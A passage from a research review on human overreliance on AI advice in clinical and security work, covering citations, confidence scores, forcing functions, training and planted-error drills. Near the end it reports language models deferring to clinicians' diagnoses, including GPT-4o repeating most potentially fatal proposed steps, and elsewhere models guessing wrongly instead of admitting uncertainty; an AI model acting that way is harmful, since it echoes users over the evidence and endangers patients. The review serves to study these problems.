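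The students had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a physics puzzle. The researchers had also instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant might mislead people less effectively. Jones and colleagues also found that the students' willingness to follow the model was high from the start and did not grow over the five conversations without feedback, which shows that trust can persist without evidence.

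Trust could still grow over longer use if people count every answer they haven't checked as correct. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time, and an analyst checks 20 of its 200 answers and catches 80% of the errors in those 20. On average, the analyst will find 0.8 errors, which is 4% of the answers checked and close to the true error rate. But an analyst who counts the other 180 answers as correct will estimate an error rate of 0.4%, less than a tenth of the true rate. If the analyst then checks less, they will find even fewer errors and may trust the tool more.

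Feedback also has to show clearly whether the AI was right. The students learned the correct answer to each question, but the physicians in Vinas's experiments learned only whether each patient recovered. A recovery doesn't prove that a label was correct, because some patients labelled "less sensitive" recover too. Much of the feedback doctors get is similarly unclear.

### What makes people feel safe

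Patients find it reassuring when a doctor checks the AI's work. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) surveyed 275 Australians. They found that 63% worried that AI tools might make errors that put their health at risk, and only 16% had high or very high trust in healthcare AI. But 88% said they would be more comfortable with AI summaries of their consultations if their doctor reviewed them first, and 91% wanted clinicians to remain responsible for the accuracy of what AI produces. The survey didn't ask whether people would accept a longer wait or a higher bill for this review, so it doesn't show how much they value it. The respondents were also unusually well educated, with 71% holding a degree.

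Their general worries had little effect on how they judged actual AI writing. Zhou and colleagues showed them two summaries of the same consultation, one by a doctor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. Of the participants, 71% would have preferred to receive the AI's summary, and most of those who correctly guessed its author still rated it higher. Some liked its warmer tone. Neither summary contained a planted error, so this preference isn't overreliance, but if one had, a friendly tone would have been a poor guide to accuracy.

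Clinicians' trust in AI depends on how sick the patient is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 acute-care clinicians. Of these, 75% trusted AI for stable patients on a ward, but only 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care. Doctors have good reason to want more checks when a mistake could kill someone, even if the AI is equally accurate for both kinds of patient, so the gap may reflect the stakes more than any belief about where AI fails. Most of the clinicians (79%) also agreed that overreliance puts patients at risk.

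For *Earning Trust in Health AI*, Adekunle, Ohaeche and Adekunle (2026) interviewed 20 people who worked in areas such as cybersecurity, data engineering and healthcare technology. The interviewees worried about data breaches, unclear standards and hospitals that aren't ready to run AI securely. They also considered human oversight essential, but a doctor can't tell from an AI's recommendation whether someone has tampered with the system.

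Whether a human check deserves this confidence depends on who does it and what they can see. Doctors reviewing a summary of their own consultation have a good chance of noticing an invented symptom because they were in the room, though they can more easily overlook a missing one. The experiments described earlier found that clinicians checking a scan or a dose often miss the AI's errors. Patients seem to have doubts too. Wolters Kluwer's *Patient trust in AI healthcare depends on transparency* reports that 73% of survey respondents worried that overreliance on AI would erode their clinicians' decision-making skills. That figure may be too high, because the company sells software to hospitals and presented the concern to respondents instead of letting them raise it.

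A weak review of AI summaries can do harm if it makes patients less careful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and patients who read them closely would catch 20% of those errors, leaving 40. If patients stop reading closely because a doctor reviews the summaries, a doctor who catches 60% of the errors leaves only 20, but one who skims and catches 10% leaves 45, more than with no review. Before a hospital tells patients that a doctor checks everything the AI writes, it should plant some errors and count how many the doctors find.

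## Do explanations, citations and confidence scores help people spot AI errors?

In experiments, showing people an AI tool's reasons, sources or confidence has often made them follow its advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Many researchers have hoped that this information would help people reject bad advice. For example, a doctor who sees that the software based its verdict on the wrong part of an X-ray should ignore the verdict. The information has helped most when it let people see an error quickly.

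### Early tests of explanations

In the first studies, people made more accurate decisions when the AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy, even if they learned nothing from the explanations. In one study, people spotted fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%.

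Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI's verdict, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

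On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation did no better (88%). On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that can't be seen in overall accuracy.

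Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing problems. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six used a deliberately biased model. One such model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia.

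Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article about the study, Malcom and Smith report that some heatmaps for the biased models highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
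|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and bad advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Because this drop is measured from their accuracy without AI, it reflects harm from bad advice, not just the loss of good advice. Heatmaps reduced the drop by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heatmaps could still prevent more than half of the harm, but the study gives no good reason to count on them.

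*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a research review, describes an experiment in which heatmaps added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the parts of the scan that had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant.

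### Explanations that make checking easy

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient, a person has to estimate every ingredient to check the list. An explanation should help more if it makes checking much easier, and so more worthwhile.

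Participants in an online experiment had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. When the researchers turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

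These results show that people can use an explanation to catch errors, but the mazes were close to ideal for this. The researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a route that passed through a wall, which is an obvious mistake. Few explanations in medicine or security make errors this easy to see. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the doctor still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. A language model can also support a wrong diagnosis with an argument that contains no obvious mistake.

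A source that people can look up may be more like the highlighted route. In the earlier example of a login from a new country, the AI tool noted that the employee was travelling. If the note linked to a flight booking, the analyst could check the travel claim in one minute instead of twenty. But a booking shows only that the employee planned to travel, and an analyst in a hurry could easily treat it as proof that the employee travelled and was the person who logged in.

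### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that physicians make this kind of mistake. Its assistant, CORA, searched clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then used the passages it found to answer questions. Each of the 46 physicians first answered a question alone, then saw CORA's answer and rated whether each cited passage contained enough information to support it. They could revise their own answer only after rating the passages.

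Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. It improved for 37 physicians and fell for only one. But how they used CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported it.

| What the physician did | Saw a supporting citation | Saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Was wrong at first and adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
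| Was right at first and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times, and in 15 of those cases they had judged that a citation supported the advice. (The other six right answers that they lost were on questions that CORA had answered correctly.)

Paying attention to the citations was reasonable. On questions where most of the physicians saw support in the citations, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the others. When a physician saw support and only one of the two was right, it was CORA in 121 of 144 decisions. Physicians who follow supported answers will therefore usually benefit, but they will have little protection when a citation is misleading.

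Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to tell whether a cited passage established the answer or was only on the same subject. For example, a guideline may confirm that the antibiotic doxycycline works for rosacea, a skin condition, without showing that it suits a pregnant patient. Citing such a passage may be more dangerous than citing nothing, because it makes the answer look verified.

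The fall in resistance from 92% to 35% is very large, but it comes from groups of only 25 and 23 decisions. The confidence intervals run from 79% to 100% and from 17% to 53%, so a real difference is likely but its size is uncertain. The researchers also didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the high ratings may partly be a result of their trust in the answer rather than its cause. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether citations do more good than harm.

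Citations might mislead people more often outside the study. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge every passage and highlighted the relevant sentences for them, whereas a busy doctor may see a link and never open it. In earlier research they cite, even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in AI answers. They also used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. On the other hand, the physicians weren't allowed to look anything up. In a clinic, they could have checked a doubtful passage against another source.

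The researchers suggest that tools should warn users when a search finds only weak evidence, and show whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject. The second suggestion is harder to carry out, because the software would have to make the distinction the physicians found difficult.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes less effort to use than an explanation or a citation because there is no argument or passage to read. But confidence scores help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the right answers tend to get higher scores.

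In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five.

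Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels but by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. When the AI gave a wrong answer with a high confidence score, people were more likely to give up a right answer. When it gave a right answer with a low score, people who had started with a wrong answer rejected its advice more often than they accepted it. Misleading confidence scores can therefore cause both overreliance and underreliance.

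Everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it shows that good labels are better than bad ones, but not that people do better with labels than without them. Bansal's experiments have the same limitation, because everyone who received a recommendation also saw the AI's confidence.

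Participants rated the AI's advice as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 out of 4) than when it was low (1.87). Their ratings differed much less between helpful labels (2.21) and misleading ones (2.09). A company that designs a tool to please its users may therefore be tempted to make it sound more certain than it should.

People also find it hard to notice when confidence scores are wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of people in the 80% group realised that the AI was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. People in this group wrongly followed the AI 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the 70% group,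 whose AI had accurate scores. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points in the 80% group and by 11.9 points in the 70% group.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. The participants also practised with immediate feedback on each answer. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and they followed fewer of its wrong answers. But they also rejected more of its right ones, so their final results did not significantly improve. The warning seems to have made them distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores. It is probably better for developers to correct the scores, where they can, than to warn people about them.

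### A traffic light for ChatGPT's suggestions

The strongest evidence that a confidence signal can help clinicians comes from the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each suggestion, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light.

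Three language models from different companies produced the rating. According to the trial's registration, which describes the plan, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each model stated how confident it was in the suggestion, and the average set the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
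- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% from the three models would average 85% and turn the light red. Using three models was meant to reduce the effect of any one model's overconfidence.

Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors lowered scores by 14 points in the same group's earlier trial, so a gain of this size would matter, but the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so it can't show which helped. The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong suggestions, so the light could have improved it by making physicians either more sceptical of the wrong ones or more willing to follow the right ones.

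The light may work less well on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers wrote the errors in the trial, so the three models only had to detect errors they might never have made. If GPT-5.1 misdiagnoses a patient, it may also rate the wrong diagnosis highly, and models trained on similar material may do the same.

Errors were also much more common in the trial than they should be in a clinic. If a red light appears for 80% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones, a larger share of red lights will be false alarms when errors are rarer.

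| Per 1,000 suggestions | Half are wrong, as in the trial | 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong suggestions | 400 | 16 |
| Red lights on right suggestions | 50 | 98 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 14% |
| Wrong suggestions without a red light | 100 | 4 |

If a tool were wrong 2% of the time, six out of seven red lights would be false alarms. Physicians might learn to ignore them, as security analysts do with unreliable alerts. Red lights would still be useful to physicians who kept responding to them, because a suggestion with a red light would be about 30 times as likely to be wrong as one without. The trial's single session of six cases was too short to show whether physicians would keep responding.

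### How often models guess

A language model can also warn its users by responding "I don't know." In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, regularly publishes the results. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and "I don't know" responses.

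Three Artificial Analysis publications show that the rate varies widely among leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The lowest rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

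A rate of 59% means that a model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 20. About 12 of its answers will be wrong, or 13% of all the answers it gives. Another model answers only 60 correctly but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the other 40, so one or two of its answers will be wrong, or about 3%. The first model answers more questions correctly, but a user who can't check the answers may be safer with the second.

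These rates also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. Someone who has learned how far to trust one model's answers may misjudge the next. The test covers factual recall, so a model that admits what it doesn't know on the test may still be overconfident when it diagnoses a patient or investigates an alert.

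### Explanations for security analysts

There is little evidence on which kinds of explanation help security analysts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* compared four styles with 24 people, half of them analysts and half graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless oddities and false alarms, four with each style:

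- A confidence display showed how likely the AI's verdict was to be right.
- A written rationale gave the AI's reasons in two or three sentences.
- A counterfactual explained what would have changed the verdict, such as the alert coming from an address that was not on a list of known threats.
- A hybrid showed the confidence display first and let the user open a rationale.

| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
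|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (out of 100) | 38 | 42 | 58 | 50 |
| "Trust calibration" (out of 100) | 54 | 63 | 71 | 78 |
| Changed their decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

People were significantly more accurate with the hybrid and counterfactual explanations than with either of the simpler styles. Counterfactuals took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than rationales, or half an hour over 400 alerts. They also required the most mental effort, so analysts might stop using them late in a shift.

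The "trust calibration" figures are scores on a trust questionnaire, so they don't show whether people's trust came closer to the AI's real accuracy. The figures for correct decisions combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so the better styles may have helped people catch errors or persuaded them to accept more good advice. Students sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, which suggests that persuasion played some part.

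Each accuracy figure is based on only 96 decisions, and every participant was given explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. The results justify testing hybrid displays in a working security operations center, but it is too early to expect the displays to reduce missed attacks.

Even an accurate confidence score can mislead analysts who don't consider what each kind of error costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that analysts should investigate an alert whenever the chance of an attack is at least:

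cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth investigating when its chance of being an attack is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. An alert labeled "85% likely to be harmless" has a 15% chance of being an attack, which is well above that threshold, even though the label makes it sound safe to close. Chowdhury and Tanvir suggest that tools should recommend an action based on how bad each error would be, instead of showing the confidence score alone.

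They tested the idea only on simulated analysts. Those who investigated alerts only when the score was 70% or higher missed more attacks than those who used the cost-based threshold, which is close to inevitable because a higher threshold means fewer investigations. The simulation can't show how real analysts would respond to such a display.

Under the scoring in Microsoft's phishing trial, the formula gives a threshold of 20%, well above the 5% of "harmless" verdicts that analysts had been told were wrong. For a company that loses 100 times as much from a missed attack as from a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%, so its analysts should investigate every email with a "harmless" verdict.

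## Which kinds of training and workflow reduce overreliance?

People follow wrong AI advice less often when they have to stop and think before seeing or accepting it. This doesn't work everywhere, and it may also make them follow good advice a little less often. Warnings about AI errors alone have been less effective in experiments. Employers can also plant errors to test their staff or have a second person check the first person's work, but how well either works depends on how it is run.

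### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a rule or design that makes people think a problem through instead of accepting the first answer that comes to mind. Medicine and aviation used them before they were applied to AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

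An online experiment in 2021 applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some rounds, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In others, participants either made a decision first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

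| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs undid slightly less than half of the damage from wrong advice. They raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the advice was wrong, which should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants probably also rejected a little more good advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the advice is better than a forced wait.

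Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared immediately. They were only slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes a starker trade-off, in which the designs that most reduced overreliance often struck people as frustrating or cumbersome. In a clinic, a doctor who resents the extra step can type in anything to make the AI's answer appear.

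*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which three forcing designs also failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking, who may need the help most.

A gentler approach is to show only part of the AI's reasoning and leave the user to finish it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But *AI Watchdog* summarises research on partial solutions which found that complete solutions worked even better. This fits the earlier maze experiment, in which a fully drawn route made the AI's errors easy to see.

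### Should the AI go first or second?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders with 70 physicians, almost all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator.

When the AI gave the first opinion, physicians saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. When it gave the second, they answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, and then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. The AI could then compare their diagnoses with its own, criticise each one and discuss them.

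Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The three-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance (95% CI: −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI: 1.1 to 16). Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among physicians who followed the instructions.

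This doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI scored 87% by itself, so anything that made physicians follow it more would probably have raised their scores. The researchers planted no errors and didn't report how often physicians accepted wrong advice. Everett and colleagues hypothesize that physicians anchor on an AI answer they see first. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12.

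The trial has more direct evidence that the AI anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answers. It had been instructed to analyse the case independently.

### When the AI agrees with the doctor

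*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in 21 versions of eight models. Each model analysed 61 published cases alone and again after reading a simulated clinician's diagnoses and plans.

When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average than they did without the list. When the list omitted it, the models included it 5.4 points less often. This drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but there was no drop for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's proposed steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for that version of Gemini.

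If a doctor gives an AI a diagnosis and the AI agrees, that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an AI independently reaches the same diagnosis in 85% of the cases where the doctor is right and 10% of those where the doctor is wrong. When the two agree, the doctor is right 95% of the time. If the AI is instead given the doctor's diagnosis first, and agrees with 95% of the right diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones, the doctor is right in only 82% of the cases where they agree.

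The simplest remedy is for doctors to write down their own diagnosis but keep it out of the prompt until the AI has answered. Doctors who do share it early should mention their doubts. In three models that Lopez and colleagues tested, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input.

Disagreement with the AI is a better prompt for a second look. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 physicians diagnose ten cases before seeing advice from GPT-5.2. A control group was told nothing about responsibility. The others were told that they had full responsibility, that they shared it equally with the AI's developers, or that their responsibility was "dynamic", with reminders when they and the AI disagreed.

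The physicians with reminders reached 72% accuracy, compared with 59% in the control group. Those with full responsibility reached 60%, no real improvement over the control group, so telling doctors that they are accountable may achieve little. Those with equal responsibility were less accurate (50%), although that difference could be due to chance.

Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu don't separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. Physicians with reminders revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have accepted more good corrections rather than resisted more bad ones. The reminders also appear only when the physician and the AI disagree, so they can't catch mistakes that both make.

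### What training teaches

AI literacy courses usually explain how language models produce text, where they fail and how to question their answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends correcting specific misconceptions as well, since many users don't know that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. It also says that benchmark scores mean little to most people, who need a simpler summary of how well a model is likely to perform.

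In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, trained physicians still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. Their training had to include hands-on practice, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, DecenTrialz's copy of the trial's registration. But every physician had taken such a course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* can't make that comparison either, because all of its medical students had attended a lecture on AI's limitations.

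In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year school students either to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this rate, but it made students reject more correct recommendations.

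Peters and Scharlau ran two image-classification experiments to test the effect of encouraging distrust, gradually lowering the quality of the AI's advice. According to TRR 318, the research centre where they work, encouraging distrust did not improve people's performance either, and tended to worsen it.

People may learn more from practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. There, they discussed common faults in AI answers. They then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

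Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the prompts the researchers suggested left out important information and tended to produce poor answers. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the answers were correct.

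The results may differ because Clerc and colleagues' workshop taught a skill, while Puppart and Aru's text gave information. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The two studies also used different tasks, and neither followed students for long.

Training can also teach people when not to ask an AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less inclined to ask it riskier questions, but no less inclined to ask safer ones. The trial measured only intentions, so it doesn't show whether people's behaviour changed.

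### Do people need to see the AI fail?

Seeing errors makes people more cautious. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 577 people in which a diagram-drawing AI was set to make errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the AI less when they saw more errors. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

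People can learn to use an AI less without getting better at recognising its mistakes. In the earlier experiment with city photographs, people who practised with feedback and learned that the AI was overconfident followed fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. None of these experiments compares practice on known errors with a warning alone, so it isn't clear that practice helps more.

Still, unlike a warning, practice can teach people to recognize the kinds of cases a tool misses. A radiologist who compares ten cancers that the software missed with ten that it found may learn what the missed ones have in common. A practice set containing only errors would mainly teach the radiologist to distrust the software. Such practice is probably best done before people start using a tool, because early experience strongly shapes how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety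 Report 2026* (2026).

### Planting errors on purpose

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose drills in which an organisation secretly adds a mistake to an AI's output and checks whether the user notices. The drills are similar to the fake phishing emails that many companies send their employees to see who clicks.

Their main example is an AI that drafts doctors' replies to patients. A drill would work like this:

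1. Managers choose an error that a competent doctor should catch, and that is serious enough to matter.
2. They assess the risk, and set up the software so that no email can leave during the drill.
3. The AI adds the error to about one in every thousand drafts. A doctor who tries to send the draft fails the drill.
4. Managers check that no harm has followed and tell the doctor about the error straight away.
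5. Doctors who fail get a warning, and further training if they keep failing. If many fail, the hospital changes the workflow or removes the AI.

Doctors should be able to suspend drills when a reply is urgent. Where any false information would be too dangerous, such as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. A security team could run drills on copies of old alerts whose cause it already knows, with the AI's verdict reversed. This would be much safer than reversing the verdict on a live alert, because closing a copy can't hide a real attack.

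Drills can do harm even when no bad advice gets through. Staff may become anxious, distrust good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Someone who rejects all advice would get a perfect score on a drill that counts only missed errors, so managers should also record how often staff reject correct advice.

Drills that plant one error per thousand drafts are better for evaluating a workflow than for ranking staff, because each person sees too few errors to be judged individually. A doctor who sends 8,000 AI-drafted emails a year would see eight planted errors. Someone who catches 80% of errors has a 17% chance of catching all eight, and someone who catches 95% has a 34% chance of missing at least one. Across 50 such doctors, however, the hospital would have 400 results, enough to estimate their average catch rate to within about four percentage points.

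It is unknown whether drills would also keep people alert when real errors are rare. One extra error per thousand would barely make errors more common, but people would learn what they had missed in a drill, which they often don't with real errors. Hunter and colleagues report no test of their idea, but they propose a trial with about 150 medical students, some of whom would encounter one or two planted errors and get feedback before continuing.

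### Adding a second person

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A second reader helps most when the two make different mistakes, but showing both the same AI output can lead them to make the same mistakes.

The British readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues caught 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the AI. If two such readers made their mistakes independently, and one reader's suspicion was enough to recall a woman, they would miss these shares of the cancers:

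| Who sees the AI's output | Cancers that both readers miss |
|---|---|
| Neither reader | 8% |
| One reader | 18% |
| Both readers | 37% |

The true figures would be higher, because a faint cancer is hard for everyone to see. The figures also apply only to cancers the AI missed, and the AI may help both readers find other cancers. But they suggest that one of the two readers should work without the AI, or at least record a judgement before seeing its output.

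Discussion doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on teams of specialists who discuss cancer patients together. These discussions often change a patient's treatment, but the effect depends on workload, leadership and how complete the information is.

In cybersecurity, two-person approval requires an analyst to get a colleague's agreement before taking a risky action, such as disconnecting a server. This can prevent commission errors, but it doesn't help when the first analyst dismisses an attack, unless closing an alert also needs two approvals.

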